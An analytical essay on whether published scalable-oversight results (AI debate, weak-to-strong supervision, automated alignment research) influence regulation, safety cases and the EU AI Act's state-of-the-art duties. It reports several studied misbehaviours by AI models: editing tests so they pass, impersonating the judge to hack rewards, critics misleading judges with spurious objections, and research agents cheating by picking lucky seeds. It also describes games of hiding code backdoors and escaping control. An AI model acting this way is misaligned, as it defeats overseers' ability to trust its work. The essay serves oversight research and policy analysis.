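# Do demonstrated AI oversight methods shape regulation and safety cases?

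## What an oversight demonstration is and how it could reach policy

Scalable oversight research develops methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem as training AI well with little human supervision. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were considering systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Researchers have since proposed many methods, but AI companies have adopted few of them. Some researchers argue that the work can still matter, because regulators can learn from published results what they could reasonably ask of developers, and developers can use those results as evidence in their safety arguments. Whether they are right depends on how laws and company decisions are made, and the evidence on that is scattered across fields as different as machine learning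 and air pollution regulation.

### Work that people cannot check

Developers train modern AI systems largely by rewarding good output, so someone or something must tell good output from bad. A program can do that for a numerical answer or a formal proof. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that no program can judge, in which an AI agent carries out a social science research project. The agent makes many choices about data and models, several of them defensible either way, and it should follow rules that the task doesn't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert reading the finished paper would struggle to judge it. Errors in the reward can also cause bad behaviour on other tasks. In slightly faulty training set-ups for software, AI systems have learned to edit the tests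 so that they always pass, and in some cases this led to dishonest behaviour on tasks unrelated to code.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers well before AI produces anything that an expert could not understand. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, they write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

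Debate is one proposed remedy. Two AI systems argue opposing sides, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides between them. The hope is that each debater will attack the weakest point in the other's argument, then the weakest point within that, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim is true if most of the published papers in a field are sound and support it, and an AI system lists two-thirds of the papers as doing so. If the claim is false, no more than half do, so the system has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those on its list. An opponent who picks one paper from the list at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a falsehood, without reading the rest. If the system had instead listed 50 papers out of 99, one false entry could overturn the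 conclusion, and the opponent would have to check all 50. The protocol lets the opponent win outright by showing that the argument is that fragile.

In the same example, if each paper's soundness needs its own argument, and so on down through *d* levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie falls to one in 4 to the power *d*, and the number of repetitions needed grows accordingly. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. They also avoid an older difficulty, that a dishonest debater can use little computation to build a false argument that an honest one cannot efficiently refute, but only for problems that break down into parts without this sort of fragility.

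*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes weak-to-strong supervision as training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for the human supervisor of a future system, and the experimenter measures how much of the strong model's ability remains despite the flawed labels.

An *oversight demonstration* is a published result showing that an oversight method works to a stated degree, on stated tasks, with stated resources. The theorem about debate partly meets this definition. It specifies how well debate works and what resources it needs, but its judge is an idealised oracle and its tasks are mathematical abstractions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical, with limited testing at scale, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats whether humans are good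 enough judges as an open empirical question.

An oversight method can require extra computing and human labour, cause delay, and reduce a model's capability. Researchers often call this burden the alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, describes the usual scale, which runs from losing nothing by aligning a system to losing all its performance, and argues that the tax can even be negative. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. The large laboratories adopted this method because it made their models more useful. One commenter objected that users complain about the resulting refusals, so the tax is still positive at the point of use. Companies will adopt a profitable method without being told to, and regulators are unlikely to require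 a ruinous one. A published demonstration is therefore most useful to policy when the method's tax falls between these extremes, where a rule could determine whether companies adopt it.

A safety case sets out, step by step and from evidence, why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A developer might claim that its coding agent will not sabotage the company's software, divide that into smaller claims about training, monitoring and permissions, and support each with evidence. A result on debate could support the claim about training. Few finished safety cases of this sort exist. Bodkin and colleagues mention a published structure for one, based on restrictions meant to hold even if the AI works against its supervisors, but say nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case of that kind.

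Bodkin and colleagues also say that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. However, Li and colleagues cite large-scale training for mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This resembles debate closely enough that the claim needs a small qualification, though work in mathematics is unusually easy to check.

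### The claim under test

Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* sets out the reasoning behind the policy claim most clearly. Steinhardt is an AI researcher at Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for evaluating AI systems. Clark (2026) summarised the essay in *Import AI 446* on 23 February 2026 and agreed with its general thesis. Jack Clark has built measurement teams at Anthropic, so both men have a professional stake in the idea. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* had earlier made a similar case for engineering that would make AI regulation enforceable.

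Steinhardt identifies two mechanisms. Measurement makes conduct visible, which makes rules enforceable, and falling costs turn a contested demand into normal practice. His leading example of measurement is methane. He says that oil and gas operations leaked huge amounts of it until infrared imaging from space exposed the leaks, that the EU then came to require satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels, and that operators now repair major leaks within days of detection. California offers some independent support. Legal Planet's *The Other Half of Climate* (2026) reports that after the Tanager-1 satellite launched, the state set up a programme to alert operators to methane plumes. The Salata Institute's *How Regulators Use Satellite Images of Methane* describes Harvard researchers comparing such images with the emissions that governments report to the United Nations, and discussing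 how to use the comparison to rewrite regulations.

Milk illustrates the effect of cost. Subsidised depots first proved that there was a market for pasteurised milk, and commercial investment then made it cheap. Steinhardt says mandatory standards then significantly reduced typhoid outbreaks. He applies both mechanisms to AI. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 already expect developers to evaluate their systems, but without reproducible tests, developers largely decide how to measure themselves. Good evaluation is also expensive, and METR, which measures what AI agents can do, often spends person-months on a single suite.

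Oversight demonstrations fit this argument imperfectly. A methane satellite can monitor an operator that doesn't want to be monitored, but a developer has to run debate on its own model, so a paper about debate gives outsiders no new view into the company. Such a paper is closer to the pasteuriser, because it shows that something can be done and what it costs. Steinhardt ranks measurement and cheap evaluation above alignment research done inside companies, because internal safety work stays subject to leadership's priorities, which commercial pressure and racing ultimately dictate. Debate researchers therefore can't simply apply his conclusion to their own work.

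When a regulator tells a developer to supervise its models properly, the developer can object that nobody knows how to supervise work no human can check, or that trying would be unreasonably expensive. A good demonstration rebuts both objections for the tasks it covers, even if no company has used the method. As the cost falls, the requirement stops being controversial, most companies comply readily, and the law only has to compel the rest.

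### Five links, each of which can fail

An oversight demonstration can change what a developer does through a legal duty only if five conditions hold. First, a result must exist, with its tasks and costs stated. Second, the people who write rules must learn of it, directly or through somebody they trust. Third, a legal test must give the result force, so the law must contain wording whose meaning changes with what is technically possible. Steinhardt quotes an EU requirement for "standardized protocols and tools reflecting the state-of-the-art"; a rule that requires only a published policy has no such wording. Fourth, the rule must bind the developer in question, and somebody must be able to enforce it. Fifth, the developer must do something it would not have done otherwise.

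A rule's effect depends on which companies it covers, as well as on whether it is binding. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator, a company that creates general-purpose AI and a firm that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard imposed on the adapting firm alone could backfire, while suitable standards on both companies improved both safety and performance. Because the model is theoretical, it shows only that such a failure is possible.

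The whole chain can be much less likely to hold than any one link. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chain would hold about a third of the time. At 50% each, it would hold about 3% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and the true probabilities are surely correlated, since a well-staffed regulator would improve several links at once. Still, most evidence shows only that one link is sound, which does little to establish that the whole chain holds. A small overall probability would not settle whether the research is worth doing, because one binding rule could affect every large developer.

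The safety case route has fewer steps and needs no legislature. A developer cites the result in its safety case, and someone with power over the release decision, such as the developer's board or a government body, has to find the argument convincing. The weakness of this route is that if nobody can refuse a release when the argument fails, the developer can write the case and go ahead anyway. Where a law requires a safety case, the two routes combine, and the result needs both a legal test under which it counts and a critical reader to judge it.

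### Three rival hypotheses

The simplest alternative is that oversight research has no effect on policy. On this view, people who draft rules respond to accidents, lobbying and public mood, and would have written the same texts if the papers had never appeared. A long reference list in a policy document would not refute this, because officials can cite research to support decisions they have already made.

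Law might also drive the research. A legislature sets a broad requirement, companies must meet it, and funding then goes to whoever can supply a method. Part of Steinhardt's evidence fits this reading at least as well as his. If the EU already requires state-of-the-art tools and good reproducible ones do not yet exist, the demand came before the supply. Dates can help show whether law or research drove the other, though not perfectly, since a promising early result may encourage a rule that leads to funding for better methods.

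False reassurance is a more worrying outcome, in which regulators hear that researchers have shown how to oversee powerful systems and relax, though the risk is unchanged. A reader's comment on Steinhardt's essay describes how this could happen. The commenter found that two AI models produced clear, readable explanations with almost no means of tracing or contesting the reasoning behind them, and feared "the appearance of accountability without the substance of it". The same worry applies to debate because it produces a readable argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can ensure a correct verdict and accurate statements without controlling what else the transcript conveys, and that AI systems can shift beliefs through their choice of evidence without saying anything false. Critics call deliberate false reassurance safety-washing, but an honest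 laboratory result can also falsely reassure a regulator who reads it as covering tasks that the researchers never tried.

These hypotheses can each be right about different rules, and no single kind of evidence can decide among them.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | How well a method works on the tested tasks, and at what cost | Whether anyone who writes rules noticed |
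| Statutes and codes | Whether the wording gives a new result any force | Whether an authority would ever rely on one |
| Court decisions | How judges weigh cost against risk in older industries | Whether they would treat an AI method alike |
| Pollution control | How a working device became the basis for a limit on an industry | Whether AI offers anything as measurable as emissions |
| Published safety cases | Where a result sits in the argument and how much rests on it | Whether a failed argument would stop a release |
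| Citation counts | Whether policy documents mention the research | Whether the mention changed a clause, or whether influence left no citation |
| Traced cases | Who carried a finding to the drafters, and what they altered | How typical this is, since people prefer to trace successes |
| Safety institutes | Whether government scientists take up results and pass them on | Whether anyone with legal power acts on them |
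| Company conduct | What developers changed, and when | Whether law, profit or an accident was the reason |

The last row bears most directly on whether people are safer, but its evidence is the hardest to interpret. Developers choose what to disclose, and a company that adopts an oversight method the year after a rule takes effect may have done so to improve its products rather than to comply.

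## What laboratory experiments on oversight have shown, and at what cost

Researchers can't tell whether a scalable oversight method worked in an experiment if nobody can check the answers. So they use questions whose answers they already know, and handicap the overseer by recruiting people without the relevant expertise, hiding a source text from the judge, or having a small model judge a larger one. They also need a baseline to compare the method with, and much of the disagreement between published results comes from the choice of baseline.

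### Early experiments and the problem of the baseline

Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people consult an AI model while they answered exam questions and questions about long passages. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the assisted people did better than either unaided people or the model alone. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators who saw a model's critique next to a summary found about 50% more flaws than they found unassisted.

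Debate researchers mostly used a different comparison, consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks. Debate also did not consistently beat a judge who answered these questions directly. Its advantage weakens, too, when the judge can read the passage. Some of the early success therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked, which is useful but different from helping a judge to reason.

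The consultancy baseline is flawed too, because it can be too easy to beat. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an AI judge that accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If such a judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often, it would be right only half the time, and almost any method would look good by comparison. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with a better calibrated judge and a Llama model trained to debate. Debate was still the only method under which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

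A fairer baseline is open consultancy, in which the model argues for whatever answer it thinks is right. This resembles how people use AI systems now, and it is hard to beat because a good model is usually right. *Confirmation bias* describes two studies in which giving people various kinds of help in judging a model's answers produced no overall gain. When the paper appeared in July 2025, its authors knew of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

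Later accounts of all these early experiments give accuracy figures and no prices.

### Debate with newer models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Subjects read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The subjects chose between two statements before and after the debate, and the experimenters arranged for about half of them to start from a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not improve with a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

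These gains are real, but a judge who ends at 57.6% is still a poor overseer, since guessing would score 50%. The 507 participants were also spread over five experiments. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carries over to related questions, on which accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that change is 1.0, so the data do not statistically support the claim. Because the experimenters assigned the consultant its side, the study does not supply the test that was missing in 2025.

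Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the second change falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Anyone who cites debate as a working method therefore needs to specify which judge it works with.

Elasky and colleagues did use the harder baseline, with models as judges. In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything gets little credit. Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 percentage points on three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly by reducing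 approvals of wrong answers, which fell by 7 to 10 points. It made no difference on the other two pairings.

The two groups differed in whether the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings that failed, judges did much less of their own checking after seeing the criticism, and tended to treat it as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could still test both conditions before relying on the method.

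*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests an alternative to debate in which the two models try to settle their differences step by step. The result again depended on the judge. This approach beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger ones. The comparison used one pair of debating models, and the paper does not report what it cost.

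### Training a model by debate

In all of these experiments, the models' weights stayed fixed during the debates. A developer is more likely to want to use debate to generate rewards during training. That is harder because the model has thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge scored it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who attacked the solution, and the critic gained whatever reward the solver lost. The experimenters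 used the correct answers only to measure the results, not to set the reward.

The baseline model learned to cheat by inserting text that impersonated the judge, which it did in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's decisions stayed about as reliable as at the start, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

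Debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, slightly above the baseline's 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. Debate worked only after the experimenters limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, critics quickly won almost every exchange by exploiting the judge's bias toward long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training with current models unless such limits are added.

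The finding may be fragile. In a concurrent study, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge and saw accuracy rise, but their critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems in that study, which the model could mostly solve before training. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet run both set-ups side by side.

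Kenton and colleagues are unusually open about the practical drawbacks of debate, though they describe them in words rather than figures. Debate needs more training steps to reach its peak, and only half of each batch trains the solver. Using separate models for the two roles would double the memory required. Debate also makes the software more complicated.

### Overseers much weaker than the system they oversee

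Aviation and nuclear regulators use numerical limits on failure. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to produce comparable figures for oversight. They had models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or contain an opponent: debate, with the judge as guard; the party game Mafia; a game of hiding and finding backdoors in code; and a role-played scenario in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

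They rated the players with Elo scores, the system that chess uses. If the guard has rating $E_G$ and its opponent $E_H$, the guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so a guard 400 points behind in a particular game would win about 9% of the time. But a model's skill at a game need not follow its general ability. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted lines that relate each model's rating in a game to its general rating, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 general points. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps, the estimates were:

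| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Escape scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's result is 1.7 points above the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin. Random play almost never wins the other games, so the results don't show that debate is four or five times as safe as the alternatives.

The percentages are also projections from fitted lines, since nobody observed a chain of models overseeing one another. The models had instructions to misbehave, and a model role-playing an escape might act differently from one actually trying to escape. The study's lasting contribution is probably its method, which measures whether the overseer or the opponent gains more as both become more capable. Its main results are win rates and don't include the cost of oversight.

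### Weak-to-strong supervision and automated researchers

Burns and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard measure for weak-to-strong supervision, the *performance gap recovered*. Suppose a weak teacher scores 60%, and a strong student trained on correct answers would score 80%. If the student scores 70% after training on the teacher's flawed labels, it has recovered half the gap, so the measure is 0.5. A value of 0 means the student did no better than the teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

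Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents try to improve this score. The teacher and student were small models, with about half a billion and four billion parameters, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

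The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, and some cheated, for instance by picking lucky random seeds. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics and coding tasks, while a second one failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect, perhaps rightly, that they failed to draw a good enough signal from the larger model, but the most realistic trial of the method so far is a null result. The $18,000 was spent on finding the method and doesn't include what a developer would pay to use it.

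Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the same approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. The experimenters disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

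The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. The size of the agents' advantage also depends heavily on which human baseline is used. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. The agents did 20% better than the best human proposal.

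Chen and colleagues estimate that each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while they paid their researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, and one person working for eight hours cost $1,200. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the graphics processors, on which 150 half-hour attempts would take about 75 hours.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on simulated audits, while Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released model, closed 72%. The weaker model helped align a stronger one, but only on behaviour that an audit could already measure. Chen and colleagues contrast such measurable failures with scalable oversight, where no benchmark can settle whether a fix has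 worked. Their result helps show how much effort it takes to fix a known fault, but it provides little evidence about supervising work that people can't check.

### Working out a price

Researchers who measure how much work oversight takes use units that can't be converted into one another. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the bits of a debate transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the right decision, a measure more useful for proving theorems than for planning budgets. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more practical measure, the share of work that people must review for the whole system to reach a chosen reliability. Two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of the work to reach 76% reliability, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

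Without a price for debate, we can make a rough calculation using hypothetical numbers. Suppose a model's ordinary answer takes 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and checking it takes a debate of six turns at 300 tokens each plus a 100-token verdict.

- Extra output per debated answer: 6 × 300 + 100 = 1,900 tokens
- Relative to the answer: 1,900 ÷ 500 = 3.8
- If the developer debates 5% of answers: 0.05 × 3.8 = 0.19, or about 19% more output overall

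Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. A debate limited to one 300-token critique and the verdict would add only 0.8 times the output of the answer, or 4% overall at the same sampling rate.

The 19% overhead excludes the tokens that the debaters and judge read. If the speakers take turns, each reads the answer and all earlier speeches. Together with the judge, they read 9,800 tokens per debated answer, not counting the question. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the overhead roughly doubles, to 39%. Hidden reasoning would add more. The debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained reasoned privately before each turn, and this reasoning can easily be longer than the speech.

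Human time could outweigh everything else. At the 5% rate, a service that produces a million answers a month would generate 50,000 debates, and reviewing each for five minutes would take a person about 4,200 hours. Users will notice the delay if they have to wait for six turns, but a check on stored answers delays nobody. The calculation also leaves out lost capability, which only an experiment can measure. Chen and colleagues did screen for it, but with only three tests, so a method could pass them and still make a model worse at something else.

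All of this concerns checking a model's answers while it is in use. A developer that uses debate in training pays for it once per model, and the cost depends mostly on the number of extra training steps.

### What a regulator could cite today

None of these results meets all four conditions a regulator would want met before relying on one: it involved a frontier model, the task was realistic, an independent team confirmed it, and someone estimated its cost.

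| Result | Frontier model | Realistic task | Independent replication | Cost given with the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues: debate with human judges | Claude Opus 4.5 as debater | No, short factual questions | None known; data and code public | None |
| Elasky and colleagues: critic and weak judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five pairings | Partly, contest programming and puzzles | None known | In words: one critique is cheaper than a full debate |
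| Kenton and colleagues: debate training | No, Gemini 2.5 Flash class | No, contest mathematics | A similar study found worse reward hacking | In words: more training steps, perhaps double the memory |
| Engels and colleagues: oversight across a gap | Mixed, older models | No, games | None known | None |
| Wen and colleagues: weak-to-strong supervision | Only in the production trial | Only in the production trial, with no clear gain | None known; code public | $18,000 to find the method |
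| Chen and colleagues: fixing known failures | Claude Opus 4.8 in one test | Partly, simulated audits | None known; code public | $4 per agent-hour, without processors |

The finding with the most independent support is that debate beats a consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites three of the teams that have reported it. This finding is of little use to a regulator because no developer would choose to deploy such a consultant. The debate training result is closer to what developers do, but an outside team couldn't repeat it exactly because Google DeepMind's mathematics problems and training algorithm are proprietary.

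Elasky and colleagues' result is probably the most usable. It would support a modest requirement that developers test two things before letting a weaker model approve a stronger one's code: whether a separate critic catches errors that the weaker model misses, and whether the weaker model checks what the critic says. The test takes few resources and can give a negative result, as it did for two of the five pairings. But it needs problems with known answers, so a developer could run it on contest programming today and would have no obvious way to run it on a research project.

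## Duties in AI law to follow the state of the art

A regulator would need a legal basis to make developers run the test that Elasky and colleagues' result suggests. The EU's AI Act is the best candidate, because one of its duties for the most advanced models depends on the state of the art. That duty covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The experts who drafted the accompanying code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

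### Which duty carries the words

Point (a) of Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires these providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Point (b), which activeMind.legal's *Article 55* also reproduces, requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention the state of the art. Point (a) mentions mitigation only as one purpose of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act itself therefore sets no explicit technical level for mitigation.

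An oversight method can fall under the duty to evaluate or the duty to mitigate, depending on how a developer uses it. Training a model by debate is mitigation, because it changes how the model behaves. Using debate to check the answers of a model already on the market is also mitigation. Testers who use debate before release to find out whether a model hid sabotage in a long piece of research are evaluating the model.

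Even for evaluation, the word "standardised" limits the effect of a new result. A protocol published last month may be state of the art, but nobody has standardised it, and one that a committee finished three years ago may be out of date. To meet both requirements, somebody has to turn the research into a procedure that other people can repeat. Steinhardt recommends this engineering work, and researchers who publish only a theorem or a win rate have not done it.

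### How companies show that they comply

Article 55 gives providers little practical detail, so Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice. Independent experts drafted the current Code, published on 10 July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed as adequate for demonstrating compliance. The Code's list of signatories has 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

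A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show that it meets them by other adequate means. The Code isn't law, but it probably influences how the Commission judges all companies, since officials need a benchmark for the alternatives.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would carry more legal weight than the Code. Under Article 55, a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Providers may rely on the Code until such a standard exists. The change could be unwelcome for oversight research because standards committees work by consensus and usually settle on methods their members already use, so a company could gain the presumption without considering anything newer. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading AI companies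 are pressing for industry-led standards, which would make this outcome more likely.

### Best practice and the state of the art

The Code's glossary defines *best practice* as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risk at a given time. It defines *state of the art* as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and *appropriate* as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. An appropriate method may be best practice, state of the art or something more innovative still, so the word describes how well a method suits its purpose, not how advanced it is.

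A method that nobody deploys can therefore be state of the art, but it can't realistically be best practice. Companies could all agree that a method is the best one and still decline to pay for it, but their agreement would be hard to prove if none of them used it. The definition of state of the art doesn't require proof of agreement. This matters in an industry of 5 to 15 companies, which could otherwise keep an expensive method out of the legal standard by not adopting it.

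The definition leaves open whether the forefront consists of the newest methods or the ones that work best. Debate training is a hard case because two similar studies reached different conclusions about whether it reduces reward hacking. A developer could fairly argue that a method has not gone "beyond best practice" until somebody has shown that it works better than what providers already do. No court has interpreted the definition, and the glossary doesn't specify how much evidence a method needs.

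### Testing that reading against the rest of the Code

The first recital is the strongest support for this reading. Recitals are introductory statements that guide how the commitments after them are interpreted. In this one, the signatories recognise that taking appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must consider, and no existing method could conclusively rule it out for a very capable agent. Taken literally, the recital would therefore push developers toward the forefront of oversight research. But "often" allows exceptions, and a recital can't turn a commitment to take appropriate measures into a commitment to use one particular technique.

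The recital on proportionality softens the demand only to a limited extent. It calls for assessment and mitigation to be proportionate to the systemic risks, applies this chiefly to the depth of scrutiny and the detail of documents, and does not mention the provider's costs. A developer could therefore rely on it directly to reject debate as an oversight method because the risk is small, but would need a further argument, perhaps from the general principle of proportionality in EU law, to reject debate because it is expensive.

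In the recital on innovation, the signatories recognise that providers may achieve equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, and that such innovations merit consideration for wider adoption. A company could therefore answer a regulator who cites debate by demonstrating a more efficient method that is at least as safe. The recital also describes how a state-of-the-art method might later become best practice, but it envisages only that companies will consider the method.

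The operative measures then use different words for different duties:

| Duty in the Code | Level it sets | Could a method that nobody deploys count? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (Commitment 1) | State of the art | Yes |
| Model evaluation (Measure 3.2) | At least state of the art | Yes |
| Modelling and estimating risk (Measures 3.3 and 3.4) | At least state of the art | Yes |
| Testing whether mitigations work (Appendix 3.3) | At least state-of-the-art techniques | Yes |
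| Safety mitigations (Measure 5.1) | Appropriate | Only if it is suitable and necessary |

Like the Act, Measure 5.1 requires less of mitigation. Its examples include filtering outputs, training a model to refuse requests, and "emerging" mitigations, such as defences against a model that tries to subvert its other safeguards. The drafters clearly had more than current practice in mind, but they offered these only as examples, and debate isn't among them. The measure also requires mitigations to be robust enough under adversarial pressure. Debate could fail this requirement, since critics without a word limit learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long arguments.

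To decide whether debate is "necessary", a developer would have to compare it with an alternative such as ordinary monitoring. Debate isn't necessary if ordinary monitoring controls the risk, but the case for it is strong if it works where monitoring fails. A published comparison of the two could settle the question for the tasks it covers. A paper that reports only how well debate did wouldn't show the regulator whether ordinary monitoring would be enough.

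Appendix 3.3 may give oversight research more influence than Measure 5.1 does. Suppose a developer has a small model approve the code that a larger one writes, and presents this to the AI Office as a safety mitigation. Measure 5.1 does not require the developer to add a critic. But Appendix 3.3 requires it to assess whether the approval step works, using techniques that are at least state of the art, and to examine whether the larger model can get around that step. The experiment by Elasky and colleagues provides such a technique. The method that Engels and colleagues used to measure whether overseers keep up with the systems they oversee also provides one, though more roughly. In practice, the Code therefore gives more legal force to research that tests an overseer than to research that proposes a better one.

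### Written reasons

A regulator can only compare a developer's choice with the research if it knows why the developer made that choice. Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report that a provider sends to the AI Office must include a detailed justification for why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable. The provider must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a provider that relies on human reviewers might have to acknowledge that its justification fails once the model produces work that the reviewers can't follow. Such a justification is close to a safety case, although the Code doesn't use the term.

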